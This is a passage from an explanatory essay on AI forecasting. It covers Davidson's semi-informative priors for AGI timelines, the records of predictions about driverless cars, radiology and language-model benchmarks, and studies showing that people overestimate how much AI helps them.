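A company's past announcements don't weaken the evidence from a test run by outsiders, unless the company chose the test or could influence it in some other way. If a system is five times as likely to pass when the company's claim is true as when it is false, and the system passes, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 percent.

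### Long failure as evidence

A forecast still needs a prior, and people who cite past failed predictions often have a second argument about what it should be. They point out that researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 without success, and take this as evidence that it is very hard and will not arrive soon.

This is a better argument than the one about unreliable speakers, because each year without success really is evidence. How strong it is depends on what one expected at the start. Let $f$ be the chance of success one would have given the first year of work. After $n$ failed years, a simple rule gives the chance for the next year as

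$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}.$$

Setting $f$ to 1/300 is like starting with 300 imaginary years of research, one of which brought success. Each real year of failure adds another year to the total. If nobody had succeeded by 2036, eighty years after the Dartmouth workshop, the chance of success in the next year would be 1 in 380. That is 0.26 percent, about a fifth lower than the initial 0.33 percent.

Under this rule, a 1 in $N$ chance of success in the first year means a 50% chance of success within $N - 1$ years, which makes different starting points easier to compare.

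| Even chance expected within | First-year chance | Yearly chance after 80 failures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.8% | 0.99% | 79% |
| 99 years | 1.0% | 0.56% | 44% |
| 299 years | 0.33% | 0.26% | 21% |
| 999 years | 0.10% | 0.09% | 7% |

Eighty years of failure should greatly lower the confidence of someone who shared the founders' hopes, but should hardly change the view of someone who always thought the work would take centuries, because that person expected those failures. So a critic who now gives human-level AI a negligible chance must have thought it extremely hard from the start, or have some reason other than the failures.

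The same applies to the idea that human-level AI is impossible. Suppose someone initially gives this a 10 percent chance of being true. If they also think that human-level AI, if possible, had an even chance of arriving in the first year, then after 80 years without success the rule raises the probability of impossibility to 90 percent. If they start with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of impossibility rises only to about 12 percent.

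### Davidson's estimate

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, used this rule to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

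Davidson began with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule sets the chance of success in the first year at one half. It gives a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, but it also implies that the field's founders should have been 91 percent sure of success within ten years. Davidson rejected the rule because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

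To find a better first-year chance, he looked at several comparable groups:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successful fields. His cautious estimate from this group was 1 in 300.
- Technologies that would transform work and society. There have been perhaps two in history, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130.
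- Well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. Davidson had the best data for this group but thought it the least relevant.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If all of them had a high yearly chance, the method would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade, so he used this group to set an upper limit of about 1 in 100.

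He put the first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. After 64 failed years, that best guess gives a chance of about 4 percent for the 16 years to 2036. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by another research group, Epoch AI, mistakenly gives 4 percent as the chance for the first year alone, which is twelve times too high.

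Davidson then dropped the assumption that every year counts equally. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly, so a year in the 2020s involves much more effort than one in the 1960s. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8 percent when he counted each 1 percent increase in total research work as one attempt, and to 15 percent when he instead counted each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. His overall estimate, which also gave some weight to AGI being impossible, was 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

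He concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a good reason to doubt that it would arrive within a few years, but could not justify a probability far below 5 percent that it would arrive by 2036. His lowest estimates, of around 1 percent, came almost entirely from assuming a low chance of success in the first year of research.

The method has serious weaknesses, many of which Davidson listed himself. The first-year chance matters more than any other input, and he chose it by judgement, based on groups that may not resemble AI. A reader's comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless, arguing that there was no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Even if there had been, the reader argues, we could learn nothing about later trials from its chance of success, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957 by getting lucky.

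To answer this kind of objection, Davidson tested a different model, in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Success is then almost impossible in the early years, but after a few decades the two models give yearly chances of success within a factor of two of each other. This is because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. The reply is fair as long as one has no idea how many steps remain.

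The larger problem is that the method leaves out what AI systems can do. It produces the same figures whether the best program plays checkers badly or can do a day of a software engineer's work. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his figures for the next few years too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make the figures too low. He meant them as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, and the starting point matters less as the evidence accumulates.

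### When the appeal is sound

Past failed predictions count most against a new one when the same speaker makes the same kind of claim on the same grounds. Suppose an executive has said every year for four years that a product will replace most lawyers within twelve months, each time citing a similar demonstration. Someone who hears this a fifth time has good reason to disregard it, because the executive has repeatedly said it when it was false and the new demonstration adds nothing to the earlier ones.

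A failed prediction can count against a new forecast by someone else if both rest on the same argument. In 1988 Moravec predicted computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010, because he expected them to match the brain's computing power by then. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions acknowledges that the hardware improved as he expected but the abilities did not follow. This counts against the argument that human-level AI must arrive as soon as computers are powerful enough. Armstrong and Sotala had pointed out that such arguments work only if the forecaster can show that no new insights are needed, and that many forecasters skip this step. Moravec's failure is much less relevant to a forecast that extrapolates from the length of the tasks AI systems can already complete, though that forecast could fail for other reasons.

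A person can be reliable about some kinds of claim and unreliable about others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the heads of AI companies as too optimistic, but also as among the most accurate about recent progress. A listener could reasonably trust their predictions about next year's systems more than their dates for AGI.

A failed prediction is weakest as evidence against a new one when the two share only their optimism about AI. Simon based his 1960 forecast on a theory of the mind that few forecasters now share and on programs that could barely play chess. That forecast's failure is a reason to ask a modern forecaster for evidence, but not to reject the evidence they give. If a claim is about what a system can do today, people can test the system, so the history of forecasts is nearly irrelevant.

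Examining a forecaster's reasons takes more work than recalling old failures, but it might have helped even in the 1960s. Muehlhauser guessed that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject then, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours of study, he thought he would probably have come closer to the more sceptical views of Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, so he may overestimate how well he would have judged.

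People's forecasts may also depend less on past failures than they say. In conversations about AI timelines, Muehlhauser sometimes seemed to change someone's mind about what the failed predictions implied, but their overall estimate rarely changed. This made him suspect that the estimate had never depended on those failures.

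## Errors in both directions during the rise of deep learning, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest and beat every rival by a wide margin. Their method was deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable weights on large collections of examples. Within ten years most AI research had adopted it. Some forecasters in that decade expected machines to replace drivers and radiologists far too soon, while most underestimated how quickly programs would improve at language and mathematics.

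### Driverless cars

Car makers gave some of the most specific dates. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* listed several in 2018. Elon Musk of Tesla had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021.

Test cars carried safety drivers, who took over when the software went wrong. In the same article, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a launch in the early 2020s would require companies to cut these interventions by more than 60 percent every year, and that progress was nowhere near that fast. Four years of 60 percent cuts would leave one intervention for every 39 at the start. The same improvement would take about 16 years at 20 percent a year, and more than 70 years at 5 percent.

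Driverless cars did arrive, but mostly as taxis. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The service stayed small for years and then grew fast. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 American markets.

Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's choice of method alone is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold difference.

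Waymo's robotaxis still have trouble in unusual situations. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026 because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The cars also depend on people. When a power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymos blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

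Empty miles are a difficulty for Waymo's business. Its cars gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

A car that could drive itself around a limited area existed before Ford's deadline, though Ford had not built it. A large self-driving taxi business took several more years. Most people in 2015 had imagined a private car that would take its owner anywhere, and in January 2026 no company claimed to have a car that could drive in all places and all weather. The forecasts therefore look a few years early if judged by the taxis, but wrong if judged by the private car.

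### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published predictions with target dates about cars, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic, but in his January 2026 scorecard he concluded that the predictions had held up well and were, overall, slightly too optimistic.

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that industry executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

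Brooks explains his success by saying that research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people wrongly assume they move together. This explains the driverless car forecasts well, but the form of his predictions also helped him. He mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which is also correct if it never happens. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars includes a year by which the event should have occurred. A forecaster who had written "not before 2050" in every row would have scored at least as well so far.

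The one serious threat to his record on cars is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks admitted in 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He defends this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) by saying that the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. That is a fair description of the promises, but a passenger who orders a Waymo today gets most of what Brooks said would take until 2032.

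He was more generous to his critics over a prediction that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote operators, and still declared the prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in a year. By December it was in 15 markets, some of which contain several large cities (the San Francisco area includes San Jose). The prediction will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

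Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. He says large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fulfilled this prediction, though he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date. It is doubtful that LLMs count, because they are a form of deep learning.

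His predictions about robots have fared best. In 2018 he wrote that no robot would give old people general physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, before 2028, and in mid-2026 he could find no reliable demonstration of even one such task. He now thinks he was too hopeful. His newer forecasts may prove less accurate. In 2025 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter to the future of driverless cars in the US, but *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that Tesla carries paying passengers without a driver in eight metropolitan areas.

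### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and he compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He added that it might take ten years, but most later accounts leave this out.

The forecast about capability was too early, but not absurd. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices authorised in the US by early 2026 were for radiology, and that some tools read certain images at least as well as trained radiologists. Performance varies with the task, and a Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says that on emergency chest and bone images AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist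 in that kind of image. It can mistake a nipple for a possible tumour, which leads to more tests.

His advice to stop training radiologists was bad. El Espectador gives a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by 26 percent or more over three decades, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, puts their average American salary in 2025 at $571,000. If medical schools had listened to Hinton, the shortage would be worse. (Not every shortage in radiology is relevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets the remark against a lack of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area, but technologists operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the scans.)

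Hinton explained the mistake in June 2026, in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He had not expected that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. Suppose radiologists spend 60 percent of their time reading scans and AI halves that time. Each scan then takes 70 percent as much of their time as before, so hospitals that do 43 percent more scans need as many radiologists as they did before.

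Hinton had also misunderstood the job. He based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only read scans. Most radiologists also weigh a patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. European law adds another obstacle by requiring a human to supervise AI used in diagnosis. Hinton was an authority on neural networks, but none of these facts was about them.

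### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

While driverless cars fell behind schedule, forecasters badly underestimated how fast language models would improve. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The platform Hypermind collected the forecasts and paid forecasters for accuracy from a prize pool of $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

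| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

In August 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025. They gave full probability distributions, so they could have allowed for a surprise, but the results on both MATH and the MMLU benchmark fell far out in the tails of those distributions.

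Some of the error on MATH was bad luck. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked much better that year, though they would still have been wrong about MMLU. The platform also limited the width of the distributions people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have saved his MMLU forecast, but he accepted that his MATH forecast was simply poor.

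Other forecasts did little better. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly bold. He believes most machine learning researchers would have predicted even lower scores, though he had no advance predictions from other researchers to check this against. He recalls at least one person calling the MATH dataset pointless because it was so far beyond any program.

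The forecasters had some evidence that might have warned them. A commenter on Steinhardt's article pointed out that scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of its publication. A low score on a new test may mean only that few people have worked on it. One such case proves little, but a collection of them would have shown forecasters how often scores on new benchmarks had jumped like this.

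"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and said that substantial progress would probably need better algorithms as well as larger models. This was partly right. Minerva was a very large model, but Google had also trained it on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common of its many answers to each problem. The forecasters were wrong to expect such improvements to come slowly.

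Forecasting went better the next year. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected. He suspects that experts do better when they write down probabilities than when they talk informally. The experts also had a large recent surprise to learn from.

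### Whether the experts were surprised

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed the wider evidence for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and nearly everyone else. Besides the benchmark contests, they relied on two surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 and 2022, and on statements by prominent scientists. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard.

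The statements are the weakest part of this evidence, since people who were not surprised had less reason to say so. The surveys are better evidence, and the earlier one is a partial exception to the conclusion. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the median dates that 352 researchers had given in 2016 for 32 milestones. By 2023, the dates had proved too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers had expected a program to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and that forecast was right.

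In the 2022 survey, a mostly new group answered the same questions. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median predicted date, and none arrived later. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would win at professional poker in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019.

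Alexander thinks the 2016 survey did well partly by luck. The typical predicted date moved only three years later in the six years between the surveys, so respondents were to some extent giving a number of years that sounded reasonable. Six or seven years was about right in 2016 as a forecast for when AI could write a history essay, but much too long in 2022. His grading of the milestones involved some judgement, but nine arrived earlier than predicted, and small changes to the grading would not balance the early and late ones.

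The errors also differed by subject. Cotra and Piper noted that the researchers of 2016 had expected too much of robots and game-playing programs and too little of programs that used language. The median respondent thought a machine would fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021, which was too early. The same group did not expect machines to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that AI systems were proving new theorems by the dozen in 2026, so that forecast was about forty years too late.

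Another set of forecasts had similar results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warned against reading this as proof that AI's influence lags behind its abilities. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI.

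### Bowman on underclaiming

Forecasters could hardly predict progress well if they had an outdated idea of what existing programs could do. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his colleagues were helping to spread such ideas by underclaiming, or understating a system's abilities or prospects. He thought they meant well and were reacting to hype.

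His main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took a standard reading test, in which a program answers questions about a passage, and added a misleading sentence to each passage. One question asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 years old in a certain Super Bowl. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl", and the program answered with his name. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39.

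Jia and Liang found a real weakness in the systems of 2017. But researchers were still citing the result years later as evidence about current technology, although the models of 2019 had already cut the error rate on the altered test by about half.

Bowman found the same delay in less obvious forms. Papers on what language models get wrong still studied BERT, which Google released in 2018, more than any other model. In a random sample he took of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, none examined a model newer than the summer of 2019, and half examined only BERT. On a test of common sense that asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT did no better than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96 percent. Anyone who read the literature as a whole would therefore compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, and might conclude that the successes were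 not real.

Bowman thought underclaiming harmed the critics' own cause. If researchers tell an employer that a program for screening job applications cannot understand language, and the employer sees it handle them competently, the employer may also ignore their warning that it discriminates. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for what more powerful systems might do. He wanted authors to test current models where they could, and to name the models they had tested instead of writing about "neural networks" in general.

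Critics of hype could reply that exaggeration by companies reaches far more people than understatement in conference papers. This may well be true, and Bowman did not deny that hype was a problem, but false statements about current systems are still false. Critics could also argue that researchers often could not examine the newest models because companies kept them private or charged for access. That excuses some of the delay, but not the choice of BERT over DeBERTa, which was freely available and could be studied with the same methods.

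A higher score on an old test doesn't prove that the weakness has gone, because developers may have fixed the particular error without fixing its cause. Anyone who suspects this can test the new model on new questions of the same kind. Until someone does, whether the new model has the same weakness is an open question, since the old result is evidence only about the old model.

Faster progress has made Bowman's problem worse. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March she already thought one of them, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete, was too cautious. Few academic papers appear within seven weeks of their experiments.

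### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticized neural networks for decades, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He began with Hinton's remark about radiologists, then made three main claims.

- Deep learning works well when rough results will do, as in sorting holiday photographs, but is unreliable in unusual cases, which makes it risky for driving or medicine.
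- Larger models might soon bring diminishing returns. Researchers had found that language models predicted text better as they grew, but Marcus said that this was a trend and not a law of nature, and that predicting words was not the same as comprehension. He cited results in which size had improved fluency more than truthfulness or reasoning.
- Progress would require hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the manipulation of symbols, as in algebra or ordinary computer code. In a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack, he noted, the best symbolic program had scored about three times as much as the best neural network.

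Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on Twitter the next month by wishing for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning gave a fuller answer in the magazine *Noema* in June. They accepted that machines needed to reason with symbols, but argued that networks might learn to do so without having the ability built in. They also wrote that critics had declared neural networks stuck many times before, and that each supposed wall had proved temporary.

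This last argument uses the same reasoning as the appeal to the hype cycle, but against the sceptics. It has the same weakness, because earlier critics' mistakes can't show that Marcus's evidence is bad.

Marcus had published articles containing questions that OpenAI's language models had answered incorrectly. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, GPT-2 answered that the clothes were at the person's mother's house. Scott Alexander, who later wrote the analysis of the surveys, showed that newer models answered many of these questions correctly, and he expected larger models to correct most of the remaining errors. Marcus replied that answering individual examples correctly did not show comprehension, and that the new models still made the same kinds of mistakes. Alexander had better evidence on how fast the models were improving,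 but Marcus was right that a model can answer a published question correctly without having the general ability the question was meant to test.

The claim about diminishing returns has proved the least accurate. Minerva's MATH score appeared less than four months after the essay. Within about a year, GPT-4 had raised the best MMLU score from 68 to 86.4 percent, a gain Steinhardt attributed mainly to larger scale. Most people remembered the essay's title, but Marcus was more careful in the text, where he wrote only that limits "may" be near.

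Marcus's claim about reliability has held up better. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that language models still invented plausible falsehoods, including legal precedents that lawyers then cited in court, and that they needed other mechanisms to keep them under control. Waymo's trouble with construction zones also fits Marcus's description of failures in unusual cases. He treated such failures as a reason to be very cautious about using deep learning on the road, but Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though they sometimes fail in ways no person would.

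The evidence on hybrids is mixed. In June 2023 the best MATH score without a calculator or other tools was 69.6 percent, so a neural network could solve most of the problems with no separate symbolic program. That August another team reported 84.3 percent with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The two systems differed in other ways, but code is symbol manipulation, and being able to run it probably helped. Marcus can fairly count this as support for combining neural and symbolic methods. LeCun and Browning could answer that the network had learned to write the code from examples, which is much closer to what they had proposed.

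Marcus has since made yearly forecasts, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

### What Dylan Matthews got wrong

Marcus and Bowman were arguing about existing systems, but it is harder to decide whether to take seriously worries about systems that nobody has built. The journalist Dylan Matthews faced that question in 2015, when he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. He was dismayed to hear more about the dangers of AI than about global poverty, and wrote in *Vox* that a promising movement risked distracting itself with speculation.

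In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong to dismiss the idea that AI might soon become very important. He does not say that he should have accepted every claim he heard at the conference, since the people there disagreed among themselves.

One rule of thumb that misled him was that mainstream institutions would respond to a real danger. If AI were dangerous, he expected computer scientists to issue joint statements, as climate scientists had, and banks and insurers to prepare. He saw neither. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have little incentive to try. Most computer scientists did not foresee the success of deep learning either, so their silence in 2015 was weak evidence that there was no danger.

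He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He thought of himself as an empiricist and gave little weight to arguments that required several leaps of imagination. He considered driverless cars a respectable subject because companies were already testing them, but he didn't extend that respect to the idea of a machine that could outsmart people. Many of the forecasts about driverless cars were too early, and the people who expected rapid progress towards more general AI were closer to the truth than he was. A working prototype shows that a technology is possible, but gives little idea of how long the remaining work will take.

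Part of his original argument still holds. In 2015 he also objected to calculations that assume so many possible future people that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any good one could do today. Such reasoning can justify almost any project if someone invents a small enough probability for it. Progress in AI has made the risk harder to call tiny, but it hasn't made this reasoning any sounder.

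Matthews says he now trusts the people who expected transformative AI more than a decade ago "much, much more". That is reasonable up to a point, because they made an unpopular prediction and were right about its main part. But his examples are people who went on to remarkable careers, such as Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so a reader can't tell how many others at the conference made confident predictions that failed. He does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often went badly wrong. He also discloses that he now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risks.

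He is still extremely sceptical when he hears a forecast that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, but he now listens to the argument, which he would not have done in 2015.

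## What inflated expectations do to users, readers and reviewers

In 2015 Matthews was judging a technology he knew mainly from other people's arguments, but people can also misjudge how much AI is helping them when they have their own experience to go on. In several experiments, people thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, or when there was no AI at all.

### Telling people that AI is helping them

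Medical researchers test a new drug against a sugar pill because patients who expect to feel better often report that they do. Some researchers who study how people use computers use a similar method. They tell participants that an AI is helping them but give them an ordinary program, then see what changes.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people unscrambled English words online. One group was told that the program would adjust the difficulty based on their errors, and another that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expression through the webcam. A control group expected no adjustment. Everyone got the same puzzles. Among the 255 people in the analysis, those told about the error-based system had higher expectations of their own performance than the control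 group, and still rated it higher afterwards. The webcam description had no significant effect. All three groups solved about 70 percent of the puzzles.

In a second experiment, 75 people each did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. This time they believed the AI would help, expecting to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They actually averaged 24.5 and 24.3, so they had underestimated how well they would do without the AI. Even after finishing, they rated their performance with the sham AI more highly. Those who expected the largest benefit also did somewhat better with it than without it, but something else about those people could explain this correlation.

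Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found an improvement in average performance. In the study, 64 people saw a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes that supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. When they thought the AI was on, they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1 percent right instead of 89.4. Practice had a larger effect on speed, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The benefit was no larger among people who believed in the AI than among those who doubted it, which would be surprising if belief caused the improvement.

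In the same experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, some had to pass a quiz on the negative description before going on. They no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

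The most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), is about "AI washing", marketing that exaggerates how much AI a product contains. 28 students used an ordinary office mouse to click on targets of different sizes and distances, in three rounds of 225 clicks. The researchers described the mouse as ordinary in one round, as having "predictive AI" that smoothed and sped up the cursor in another, and as using a sensor under the student's other hand to read the body's signals in a third. They also staged a small connection error to make the AI more believable.

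| Average result | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

Expectations rose by two points on a seven-point scale, but no other measure changed by a statistically reliable amount. Usability scores varied so much between students that the biosensor's apparently much lower score could be due to chance. In interviews, though, students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. None of them suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked about deception.

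Most of the 28 students came from technical subjects. The study was too small to detect effects below medium size, so it would probably have missed a benefit as small as the one in the letter task. The three studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The promise of AI usually raised expectations a good deal, but it changed performance slightly or not at all.

These results give reason to distrust testimonials, because someone who praises a new AI product may be responding partly to its label. But none of the participants had a working AI tool, so the results don't show that people who use one are imagining its benefits.

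### Programmers who thought they were faster

For real tools, the best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can time the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, traces much of the early optimism to one experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports that programmers were asked to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took about 56 percent less time. According to the review, GitHub's own researchers ran this two-hour exercise with 95 developers, and its result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) notes that the participants underestimated the gain, guessing that Copilot had made them about 35 percent more productive.

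A web server of this kind is a standard exercise, and Copilot's model had probably seen many similar ones in training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on it. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

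The table shows what each estimate would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
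| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings suggest that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

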